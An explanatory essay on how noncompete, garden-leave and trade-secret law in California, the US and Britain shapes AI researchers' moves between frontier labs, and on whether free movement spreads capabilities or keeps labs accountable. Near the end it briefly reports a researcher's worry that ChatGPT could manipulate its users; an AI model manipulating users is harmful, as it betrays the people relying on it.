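# Noncompete bans and the movement of AI researchers between labs

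## What the law allows in California, the rest of the United States and Britain

A noncompete clause in an employment contract bars an employee from working for or starting a competitor for a set time after leaving. Employers use noncompetes to keep experienced staff and their knowledge away from rivals. The clauses matter to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, because relatively few researchers know how to build such models and the labs constantly recruit them from one another. Most of the leading American labs have their headquarters in California, which has voided noncompetes since 1872. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is based in London, where courts enforce noncompetes if they are reasonable. People disagree about which arrangement is safer. Free movement may spread dangerous know-how between labs, but it may also keep labs accountable,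 because staff who distrust their employer can leave and keep working in the field.

### The clauses in a researcher's contract

A twelve-month noncompete bars a researcher who trains language models at one lab from doing the same work at another for a year after the job ends, however carefully they protect the first lab's information. Garden leave is a period in which a departing employee is still paid but may not work for the old employer or a new one. A researcher with six months of garden leave who resigns in January stays at home on full salary and joins the new lab in July. Both arrangements delay the move in much the same way, but employment and pay continue during garden leave, while a noncompete begins after the job ends, often without pay.

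A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, is a promise not to disclose or use an employer's confidential information, and it lasts after the job ends. It lets a researcher start at a new lab immediately, but not use or disclose the old lab's unpublished training methods there. Those methods may also be a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An owner can sue over a stolen trade secret even without a contract, and labs have done so.

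A non-solicitation clause bars a leaver from approaching the old employer's customers or staff, so the researcher could join the new lab but could not offer jobs to former teammates. A nondisparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the employer, which would stop the researcher from telling a newspaper that the old lab had rushed its safety tests. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that DeepMind staff in London object to contractual limits on what they may say.

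### California

California's rule is now in section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which voids a contract by which "anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession, trade ...", but only "to that extent". The noncompete is therefore void, while the rest of the employment contract, including its confidentiality terms, remains in force.

Although the statute's wording is absolute, federal courts in California for years read into it an exception for narrow restraints that closed only a small part of the market to the departing employee. The California Supreme Court rejected that exception in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards had joined the accounting firm Arthur Andersen on terms that, in the law firm KMTG's summary, barred him for eighteen months after leaving from doing the same kind of work for the firm's clients. He remained free to practise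 his profession for anyone else. The court still held the restraint void. It reasoned, in a passage quoted by the law firm TroyGould (2018), that the legislature could have written the statute to forbid only unreasonable restraints if it had wanted to.

In a footnote, the court declined to rule on a supposed exception for protecting trade secrets and on the clause that forbade Edwards to recruit Andersen's staff. The law firm Epstein Becker Green concluded that an employer could still stop a former employee from using trade secrets to solicit customers. Devitt, Costello and O'Donnell (2024) point out in *California Doubles Down on its Noncompete Prohibition* that California courts have also found restrictions on soliciting customers and employees to violate section 16600. A research lead who moves to a rival and then hires half of the old team is therefore fairly safe legally in California,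 as long as nobody takes the former employer's files.

Employers kept putting void noncompetes in contracts, and the California Legislature complained of this in its findings for SB 699, one of two statutes that took effect on January 1, 2024. A void clause can still keep employees from joining a competitor if they believe it is valid. The other statute, AB 1076, therefore required employers to write individually to current staff, and to anyone they had employed since the start of 2022, by February 14, 2024 to tell them that any such clause was void. Employers who failed to do so faced a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. AB 1076 also wrote *Edwards* into section 16600, so that a noncompete is now void "no matter how narrowly tailored" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 16600*). A further subsection extends the section to contracts to which the restrained person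 is not a party. On its face, this would cover an agreement between two labs not to hire each other's researchers.

SB 699 prohibits employers from signing a void noncompete or trying to enforce one, regardless of where and when it was signed. Employees can sue for damages or an injunction and recover their legal fees if they win, but an employer that wins cannot recover its own.

Section 16600 has exceptions for the sale of a business, the dissolution of a partnership and the ending of an interest in a limited liability company, but only the first matters much in AI. Someone who buys a start-up pays partly for customers and know-how that the founder could take back by opening a competing firm, so California lets the seller promise not to compete where the business operated. A founder who sells a start-up to Google or Meta can therefore be bound by a noncompete that neither company could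 impose on an ordinary Californian employee. Engineers who join the buyer through the deal but sell no stake of their own remain free to leave for a competitor.

Some of the largest AI deals have instead been acqui-hires, in which the buyer hires a start-up's people and may license its technology but leaves the company in place. Google paid more than $2 billion in such a deal for part of the team at Character.ai, a chatbot company, and for Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. In June 2026 Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). A buyer's ability to enforce a noncompete against a founder after such a deal would depend on whether the founder had sold an ownership interest or only taken a job.

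California can enforce its rule beyond its borders only to a limited extent. Many employment contracts contain a choice-of-law clause, which says which state's or country's law governs the contract, and federal courts have honoured such clauses despite SB 699. Bloomberg Law's *California's Noncompete Ban Getting Sidestepped in Court Rulings* (2025), an article by three lawyers at the firm Gibson Dunn, describes three cases. In one, Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, worked from New York under a contract that named Massachusetts law. He claimed California residence days before resigning to join a Californian rival, and had reportedly leased an apartment, bought a car and registered to vote there. He sued under SB 699 on the day he resigned. A federal court in Massachusetts applied Massachusetts law and enforced the noncompete, and the appeals court affirmed its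 injunction. In another, *Poer v. FTI Consulting*, a court in California turned away a remote employee who lived in Nevada, served Californian clients and had a contract under Maryland law.

Hermalyn and Poer had weak ties to California, so their defeats are a poor guide for a researcher who really lives there. *NetRoadshow v. Carrandi* is more troubling. The employee had moved to California and kept working from there for her Georgia employer, yet a federal court in Georgia applied Georgia law, because under its test only Georgia's own policy counted. Researchers who have worked for a lab in California throughout are much safer, because Section 925 of the state's Labor Code allows an employee who mainly lives and works in California to void a clause that imposes another state's law, unless the employee's own lawyer negotiated it. The people at risk are those who leave a job in Seattle, New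 York or London for one in San Francisco.

### The federal rule that never took effect

A national ban would have removed that risk for Americans. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair competition, issued a rule that would have banned almost all new noncompetes between employers and workers and voided almost all existing ones. Senior executives' existing noncompetes would have stayed in force, but employers could not have imposed new ones on them. The rule defined a senior executive as someone who earned at least $151,164 a year and held a policy-making position. A researcher who earned several million dollars a year but had no authority over company policy would not have qualified, so any existing noncompete would have been voided. Garden leave on full pay would have remained lawful, because an employee on garden leave is still employed.

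The FTC's case for the rule was mainly economic. It estimated that noncompetes covered about one in five American workers, some 30 million people, and that a ban would raise the average worker's earnings by $524 a year. It also expected 8,500 more new businesses a year and a rise in patenting of between 20% and 34%, figures that the British government repeated in the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). These gains would come from people taking ideas to firms that will use them, or founding such firms. However, the FTC estimated that spending on research and development would either stay the same or fall by up to 8.1%. A company may invest less in knowledge that employees can take with them when they leave. The Department found no consensus among researchers on whether bans raise or lower innovation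 overall.

Ryan, a tax services firm in Dallas, challenged the rule, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, joined the case. In August 2024 a federal court in Texas set the rule aside, holding that Congress had never given the FTC power to write substantive rules about unfair methods of competition. The court also found the rule "arbitrary and capricious", the standard by which American courts judge an agency's reasoning, because the FTC had imposed a sweeping ban on limited evidence without properly weighing narrower ones. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the order protected every employer in the country because the court read the governing statute as not allowing relief for the parties alone.

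The FTC appealed, but its leadership changed with the administration, and on September 5, 2025 the commissioners voted 3–1 to stop defending the rule. According to the Chamber, the appeals court dismissed the main appeal three days later. Ferguson (2025), joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, gave the majority's reasons in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*. Both had dissented when the Commission adopted the rule. They held that the FTC Act did not give the Commission authority to issue it, and that Congress could not have delegated such broad power even if it had tried. They also objected that the rule invalidated 30 million existing contracts and overrode the laws of all fifty states on a type of contract that had been lawful since the eighteenth century. Holyoak had also argued that the empirical evidence did not support a general ban.

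Ferguson himself called noncompetes potentially "pernicious" and faulted the previous Commission for bringing only four noncompete cases in four years while its staff spent time on a doomed rule. Both camps agreed that some noncompetes do serious harm, but they disagreed about whether an agency may ban all noncompetes without a new law from Congress and whether the evidence justified a complete ban.

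The FTC can still challenge noncompetes one employer at a time. The day before it dropped the appeals, it ordered Gateway Pet Memorial Services, a pet cremation company, to stop using them, with limited exceptions. It also asked the public to report employers that impose noncompetes, and Ferguson promised warning letters to firms in industries where they are common. The Gateway order is only modestly encouraging for AI researchers. Paul, Weiss note that the FTC objected to clauses that were too broad in area and duration and covered nearly all of the company's employees, whatever their job. The FTC would find it harder to challenge a lab that reserved noncompetes for a few dozen highly paid specialists.

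### Staff outside California

The rule's failure changed almost nothing for OpenAI, Anthropic or the Californian staff of Google and Meta, whose noncompetes were already void. It mattered more in Washington State, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters. Washington bans noncompetes only below a pay threshold, which was $123,394.17 for employees in 2025, according to the Department for Business and Trade. Experienced AI researchers at either company typically earn more than that, so the state ban does not cover them. The federal rule would have freed nearly all of them.

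New York, where several labs have offices, has no ban because Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed one in December 2023. Its courts have long enforced noncompetes that they find reasonable. Texas courts apply a reasonableness test under a state statute. Florida has moved furthest from California, with a 2025 law that allows noncompetes of up to four years for well-paid employees. Few frontier researchers work in Florida, but a lab that opened an office there could use noncompetes to stop its staff from joining competitors, which labs in California cannot do.

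### Britain and Google DeepMind

In Britain an employer can enforce a noncompete only if it can show that the clause is reasonable. The clause must protect a legitimate business interest, such as confidential information, and go no further than that interest requires. The Department for Business and Trade thinks courts would accept a noncompete longer than twelve months only in exceptional circumstances. It estimates that about five million employees in Great Britain have a noncompete, typically lasting around six months.

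This test favours the employee in principle, but a court applies it only if somebody brings a case, and the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs. In a survey for the previous government, about half of respondents thought their employer would be likely to enforce a noncompete. The Department worries that workers obey clauses that no judge would uphold. The California Legislature had found something similar in its own state, where every such clause is void.

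DeepMind's contracts are the best-known example in AI. Fortune (2025) described reported noncompetes of six to twelve months that kept some researchers from joining rival firms. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) added that the terms applied especially to people working on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and that some senior researchers faced a year of paid garden leave. The press reports don't clearly separate noncompetes from garden leave, so it is hard to tell how much of the year falls before the job ends and how much after. One former employee told Business Insider that few employers will sign someone who can't start for a year. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair" over their notice periods and noncompetes.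 He was in a position to know, but he also worked for a company that wanted to hire these people.

Google replied that its contracts were "in line with market standards" and that it used noncompetes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests". The second phrase uses the language of the legal test. It is uncertain how a court would apply that test to a Gemini researcher, because both sides could cite the speed of the field. Google could argue that a rival would gain most from a researcher's knowledge in the first months. The researcher could reply that this knowledge is out of date well within a year, so twelve months is longer than Google needs. Continued pay helps Google's case because it removes the hardship that makes judges wary of long restraints.

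TechRepublic reported that some researchers in Britain have considered moving to California to escape their noncompetes. SB 699 gives them a reason to try, but American rulings on choice-of-law clauses suggest that the move would not reliably free someone whose contract was signed in London under English law.

In May 2023 Britain's Conservative government said that it would cap noncompetes at three months, but it never did. Its Labour successor published the working paper in November 2025 and asked for views on a cap, a complete ban, a ban below a salary threshold, and a combination that would ban noncompetes for lower earners and cap them at three months for higher earners. A ban below a threshold would not by itself cover AI researchers, because they earn too much. The Department recognised this, and one reason it gave for the combined option was that the cap would apply in "tech and AI",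 where it had heard that noncompetes hold back competition.

The pressure since then has come largely from AI companies. Twenty-two founders and executives published an open letter against noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave on September 29, 2026 (Koopman, 2026, *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*). The signatories included the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and Synthesia. They called labour mobility a "collective action problem" because no company wants to drop its restrictions while its competitors keep theirs. The letter originated with Inherent Labs, a start-up whose founders came from DeepMind, according to a Ukrainian-language report by Сизов (2026), *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*.

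Ten days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation so that noncompetes would no longer be a barrier to hiring for start-ups and growing firms. Ingham (2026), in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*, noted that he gave neither its scope nor a timetable. Lobby groups for banks and consultancies immediately asked him to adjust the rules but keep the clauses. Crane (2026), in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, a note from a London barristers' chambers, observed that the government clearly intended to act but nobody yet knew how. Experts told Law360 that the Budget that followed gave employers little more clarity (*Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*). Until Parliament passes a law, the reasonableness test continues to govern DeepMind's contracts.

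The new law's effect will depend heavily on whether it covers garden leave. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, argued that firms would respond to a ban by lengthening garden leave, and in their letter the founders similarly warned about reforms that dealt only with noncompetes. An employer with DeepMind's resources could easily afford to replace noncompetes with longer garden leave. But Burnham also spoke of lengthy notice periods, and a limit on those would shorten garden leave too, because employers usually impose it during the notice period.

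## The view that free movement spreads capabilities and secrets

Google defends its noncompetes as protection for its business, but someone worried about dangerous AI could also defend them on safety grounds. Much of a leading lab's advantage is know-how in its researchers' heads. A confidentiality agreement forbids departing researchers to share it, but their old lab will rarely detect a breach. So a rival catches up a little each time it hires from the leading lab. As its lead shrinks, the leading lab has less time to test a model, or to hold it back, before a competitor releases something equally capable. A noncompete or a long garden leave would slow this, because some of the researcher's know-how would be out of date by the time they joined the rival.

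Nobody prominent in AI safety appears to have defended noncompetes on these grounds. The individual steps of the argument have advocates, but most are lawyers and economists writing about other subjects, and some of them want the law to restrict noncompetes further.

### From know-how to a race

Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, distinguished information, which anyone can send across the world, from tacit knowledge, the skill and experience needed to make an idea work. Tacit knowledge moves most effectively with the people who have it. At an AI lab it might include how to recognise a training run that is about to fail, or which promising methods stopped working in larger models. The economists Kate Reinmuth and Emma Rockall also emphasise that inventors know which ideas their colleagues tried and abandoned. Published papers seldom report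 such failures, so a rival without this knowledge may have to spend money repeating them.

Gilson also explained why employers struggle to keep tacit knowledge from leaving. Employees may use their general skills and industry experience in a new job, but not the old employer's trade secrets, and the line between the two is blurred. A researcher who avoids a certain training method because it failed at the last lab may not know whether that knowledge is a trade secret. The old lab is unlikely to find out, because it cannot see how its competitor makes decisions. Gilson quoted the legal scholar Robert Merges, who observed that trade secret suits against former employees rarely succeed if the employees "take nothing tangible with them". Unfinished inventions are even harder to protect. An idea belongs to the employee until it is complete and recorded in writing, so an employee can wait until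 after leaving to write it down.

The idea that a larger lead allows more caution comes from work on AI races. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a close race is more dangerous. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed a similar worry about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

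This last step has the least evidence behind it. Armstrong and his co-authors derived their result from a model, and a real lab with a large lead could use it to pursue profits or to extend the lead. The argument also assumes that researchers move from the leader to its followers. Moves from followers to the leader widen the lead, and noncompetes would block those too. Noncompetes would also protect the leading lab's secrets regardless of how careful the lab was.

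### What economists have measured

The evidence that knowledge moves with people is much better. Gilson wanted to explain why Silicon Valley had pulled ahead of Route 128, the technology district outside Boston. AnnaLee Saxenian's study of both regions had found that Californian engineers moved constantly between firms and took ideas with them, while engineers around Boston tended to stay with one employer. She attributed the difference to business culture. Gilson thought the law had shaped that culture, since Massachusetts enforced noncompetes and California did not. California's rule was far older than the computer industry, so nobody had designed it to help that industry. But it still solved the collective action problem the British founders described in their letter, because it bound every company at once.

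Gilson's thesis rests on a comparison of two regions that differ in many other ways, as Reinmuth points out in an interview (Smith, 2026, *Noncompetes and the spread of ideas*). *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2023) instead compares states that changed how strictly they enforced noncompetes with states that did not, using 26 changes between 1991 and 2016. In one of them, Ohio's Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that an employer could impose a noncompete on existing staff without giving them anything extra in return. Patenting in Ohio then fell relative to a statistical stand-in built from states whose law had not changed. Moves by inventors between Ohio firms also fell sharply.

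Across all 26 changes, Reinmuth and Rockall found that a typical tightening of the law cut the share of inventors who changed employers by 31% after five years, and by 64% among inventors at firms backed by venture capital. Corporate patenting fell by about 14% overall and by 32% in young technological fields, which include much of modern software. Companies also cited their own earlier patents more and other companies' patents less, which suggests that they were learning less from one another. If firms had merely switched from patents to secrecy, patents on processes should have fallen more than patents on products, because processes are easier to hide, but they did not.

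Other studies complicate the explanation. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) also found that stricter enforcement limits inventors' moves and the spread of knowledge, but that it encourages firms to spend more on research and development. Contigiani, Barankay and Hsu studied a legal doctrine that lets employers block some moves to protect trade secrets. Innovation fell in states that adopted it, but they found no support for the idea that it fell because inventors moved less and so combined fewer ideas. This doesn't refute Reinmuth and Rockall, who studied a different legal rule, but it shows that a fall in patenting alone doesn't prove that knowledge has stopped moving.

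Economists generally count the spread of ideas as a benefit. *The Economics of Noncompete Clauses* (Starr, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that noncompetes and their enforcement lower innovation, wages and mobility. Someone who fears that capabilities are spreading too fast would read the same findings as evidence for noncompetes, because they want less learning between rivals and slower progress in young fields. But the findings also include higher research spending under noncompetes, which could speed up the leading lab's own progress, and methods for making models safer also spread when researchers move. The size of the effect on AI is unknown because these studies count patents across many industries and labs keep many of their training methods secret.

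Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) studied the sharing of secrets directly in *Clause and Effect*, a field experiment published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. They worked with an investment firm that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. Every contract included a confidentiality agreement. At random, some contracts also had a six-month noncompete, either prominently on the first page or in its usual place on page seven. Recruiters who took the job reviewed eight confidential résumés for a vacancy at the firm. About four weeks later, a competing firm offered them work finding candidates for a similar vacancy. They could do this most easily by handing over the first firm's résumés, which the researchers had altered slightly so that they could recognise them.

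The noncompetes had no detectable effect on who joined the competitor until the first firm sent recruiters a reminder of their obligations. After that, moves to the competitor were 36% lower among recruiters offered the prominent clause and 52% lower among those offered the one on page seven than among those offered no noncompete. The clauses deterred recruiters from moving even in states that do not enforce them. Only about 4% of those who had done the first firm's task ever shared one of its résumés, and Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that noncompetes reduced sharing. Experts who had forecast the results expected much more sharing and thought noncompetes would reduce it.

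Cowgill and colleagues conclude that noncompetes added no protection beyond the confidentiality agreement, and that they could rule out even small effects. This is good evidence that most people keep documents confidential when they have promised to, even when breaking the promise would be easy and profitable. It is weaker evidence about whether preventing people from moving also prevents leaks. The noncompetes reduced moves only after the reminder, and by then only about 1% of recruiters without a noncompete were sharing résumés, which left little leakage to prevent. An effect that is small in percentage points could still be a large share of a rate that low.

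The recruiters also differ from AI researchers. They were paid for at most one hour of work, at $25 or $60, and the secret was a set of files they could send or withhold. An AI researcher may have spent years absorbing a lab's methods and cannot leave that experience behind when solving a new employer's problems. A rival may also pay millions of dollars for that experience. Cowgill and colleagues caution that their result applies most directly to résumés and client lists, and may extend less to other trade secrets. The experiment is therefore evidence against using noncompetes to protect a lab's code and documents, but it provides little evidence about know-how.

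### Trade secret law as the alternative

A lab that cannot use noncompetes can still sue over stolen secrets. According to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, AI companies are turning to such suits partly because they have few other ways to protect their technology. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, courts in some states can bar people from a new job that they could not do without drawing on their old employer's secrets, even if they have taken nothing and mean no harm. Gilson warned that this doctrine could let judges use trade secret law to impose what amounts to a noncompete. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) for much the same reason. A California lab must therefore show that someone has misused a secret or is threatening to, and cannot rely on the similarity of the two jobs.

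xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, discovered how demanding this is. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had planned to join OpenAI, and alleged that he had admitted taking secrets about its Grok models. A month later it sued OpenAI itself for allegedly poaching staff and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported, she found that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and had instead pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence. Lin refused, because it should have investigated before it sued (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)).

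xAI's amended complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026), xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted the secrets behind Grok 4 because it was behind in reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good outputs, which Li understood well. This is the safety argument's third step in the form of a legal claim: a lab that has fallen behind hires someone from a competitor to catch up. On June 15 Lin dismissed the case permanently. She held that interviewers routinely ask candidates about earlier projects, and that a contrary ruling could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that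 his presentation contained any (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026)).

The ruling gives Californian labs wide freedom to hire from one another and to ask candidates what they have worked on. It is not evidence that xAI's know-how reached OpenAI, which said that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. It also does not prove that no know-how reached OpenAI, because the case ended before xAI could demand OpenAI's internal documents. The law firm Beck Reed Riden points out in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that the court therefore never considered how xAI could have proved that OpenAI used a stolen secret. Proving this would be hard even with the documents, because a researcher's advice to try one training method before another leaves little evidence, unlike stolen source code, which can turn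 up on a competitor's computers.

Suits against individuals who copy files have better prospects, and Gilson accepted that trade secret law gives employers real protection in such cases. xAI's suit against Li was still active when Lin dismissed the one against OpenAI, and Li denies wrongdoing. Apple and OpenAI are also suing each other over files. Apple sued first, alleging that an employee had taken confidential information to OpenAI. OpenAI then alleged that an employee had shown senior Apple executives 1,000 files about an unreleased product, months before Apple began making AI products. Apple replied that there was no evidence for this and that it has procedures to stop new employees from sharing such material (Canadian HR Reporter's *Open AI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring* (2026)). If either company proves its allegations, its case will show that trade secret law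 can apply to a hiring company as well as the person it hired, though it will show this only for documents.

Trade secret law protects a lab fairly well against a departing researcher who copies its files, but offers little protection against one who remembers what worked. A noncompete covers both cases, but only by keeping the researcher from using any of their skills at a competitor, including skills the old lab has no right to protect.

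### How much delay a leave could buy

One objection is that ideas spread anyway. Researchers publish papers and talk to friends at other labs, competitors study each new model for clues about how its developer built it, and two labs often have the same idea independently. Stopping one researcher from joining a competitor would then do little to keep an idea within a lab.

How long a leave between jobs keeps an idea from a rival depends on how soon the rival would have found it without help. Suppose a researcher knows one valuable idea that the rival would find independently in *r* months. If the researcher starts work at once and shares the idea, the rival has it immediately. If the researcher first takes a leave of *L* months, the rival gets the idea when the leave ends or when it makes the discovery itself, whichever is sooner. The leave therefore delays the rival by at most the smaller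 of *L* and *r*.

Press reports describe leaves of up to twelve months at Google DeepMind. If *r* is 3, the rival finds the idea on its own after three months, and the remaining nine months of a twelve-month leave protect nothing. If *r* is 18, the leave delays the rival by the full twelve months, and the researcher's arrival still saves it six months of searching. These delays are upper limits, because a second leaver might bring the same idea sooner, and a rival that had the idea on the first day might need months to use it.

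Nobody has measured *r* for a frontier lab's secrets. One might guess it from how long a follower takes to match the leader's models. If that gap were three months and individual secrets lasted only that long, a twelve-month leave would delay a rival no more than a three-month one.

However, such a gap compares whole models, not single secrets. A developer can match a competitor's model by using different methods or more computing power, without ever discovering a particular secret, so *r* for that secret could be much longer than three months. This is especially likely for failed experiments, because a released model gives outsiders few clues about what its developers tried and abandoned. Many researchers in the industry also already change labs freely, and the gap might be wider if they could not.

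The effect of the three-month cap that the British government has considered for higher earners depends on *r*. If rivals find most ideas within three months anyway, DeepMind would lose almost no secrecy under the cap, and its researchers could start new jobs up to nine months sooner. If its most important ideas would otherwise stay secret for eighteen months, the cap would let departing researchers take them to rivals after three months instead of twelve.

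## The view that free movement keeps labs accountable

The freedom that lets researchers take know-how to a competitor also gives them some power over their employer. Suppose a frontier lab promises to test every model for dangerous abilities before release, then skips the tests to meet a launch date. In California, researchers who object can start at a competitor within weeks for much the same pay. If they leave, the lab loses their scarce skills and perhaps months of progress, so managers who expect this have a reason to keep the promise. Managers also take internal complaints more seriously when they know the people complaining could easily leave.

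A twelve-month noncompete weakens this threat for researchers who want to work for a competitor, because resigning in protest would mean a year away from a fast-moving field. An ordinary noncompete doesn't stop researchers from resigning to teach or advise a government, though garden leave would delay even those jobs.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, which means leaving an organisation, from voice, which means complaining in the hope of changing it. He thought voice works better when the people complaining could credibly leave. But he warned that easy exit can weaken voice, because those who care most about quality are often the first to go. His example was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to demand improvements had switched to the roads, and the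 railway could survive without their money because the state supported it. A well-funded lab could ignore departures in the same way if it thought it could manage without its safety researchers.

Hirschman also saw that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose output affects everyone. Parents who move a child to a private school still live among people educated in public schools. Researchers who think a lab's models could cause a catastrophe also face that danger wherever they work. Hirschman thought that for people in this position, exit means resigning in protest and fighting the organisation from outside.

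### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, resigned in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with a group of colleagues in 2021. They believed that models would keep getting more capable as they grew, and that safety work had to keep pace. Amodei later said that arguing with someone else's vision is less productive than building your own. OpenAI lost several of the people behind GPT-3, its largest language model at the time, but there is no public evidence that it became more careful in response.

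Any effect on OpenAI came later and less directly. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the development of more capable models to specific safety measures. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's example may have encouraged them, although the British government was also asking labs for such policies. Anthropic also gave safety researchers who lost faith in OpenAI somewhere else to work on leading models.

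But Anthropic's founders also added a competitor to the race, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model extra teams can increase the danger. Anthropic's defenders reply that other companies would have joined the race anyway, and that a safety-minded lab should be among the leaders. Nobody can test this, because nobody knows how fast OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic. California's ban on noncompetes made the founding quicker. Anthropic announced $124 million in funding in May 2021, when an enforceable twelve-month noncompete would still have kept its founders from competing with OpenAI.

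### The OpenAI staff revolt

The largest collective threat to leave an AI lab came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with the board. A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a new AI lab to lead and promised to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal.

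Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that all three had focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He said their removal "sort of sealed the deal" on a cultural change that had already worried him.

The revolt showed that a threat to leave can be powerful when almost everyone joins it and another employer will hire them all at once. If OpenAI could have enforced twelve-month noncompetes, Microsoft would have had to wait until late 2024 to hire the staff, and the board might have held out. But the staff used their power against the board, which was supposed to oversee the company. Many also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of their shares that valued OpenAI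 at about $86 billion.

In the staff's defence, the board had barely explained its decision, and the signatories questioned its competence. OpenAI later said that an outside law firm had traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said instead that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes. Some signatories cared about safety. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for AGI, was among the first to call for Altman's return, and he resigned less than a year later. Free movement gave the staff more power to get what most of them wanted, and in November 2023 most cared more about Altman's return than about having an independent board.

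### Jan Leike's move to Anthropic

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. According to press reports, the team never received the promised computing power. Both leaders left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month he joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research.

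OpenAI disbanded the team and, that same month, set up a board committee on safety and security that included Altman. The committee may have been partly a response to the departures, but it did not provide what Leike had asked for. Leike saved his research programme by moving it to another lab, and a twelve-month noncompete would have interrupted it until 2025.

John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, also went to Anthropic in 2024, but left within months for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Lilian Weng, who had led OpenAI's safety systems team, went there too. Kokotajlo estimated that about half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term AGI safety had left by August 2024. He told Fortune that people focused on this work were "being increasingly marginalized".

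This looks like the loss of critics that Hirschman warned about. If the most safety-minded researchers gather at one lab, the least careful lab may end up with few critics while it builds equally powerful models. However, losing critics does the most harm at a lab that still listens to them, and internal criticism had already failed at OpenAI before Leike left. A noncompete might have kept him there longer, but it could not have made managers listen to him or given his team more computing power.

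### The resignations of 2026

The safety staff who left in 2026 had varied complaints. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he did not say exactly why he was leaving, but wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week in a *New York Times* essay. She objected to the company's advertising plans and to ChatGPT's potential to manipulate its users.

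In July OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left during a reorganisation that put the safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a head of research. Merging the teams could bring safety staff closer to the people who build the models, but it could also leave them with a boss whose main concern is the next model.

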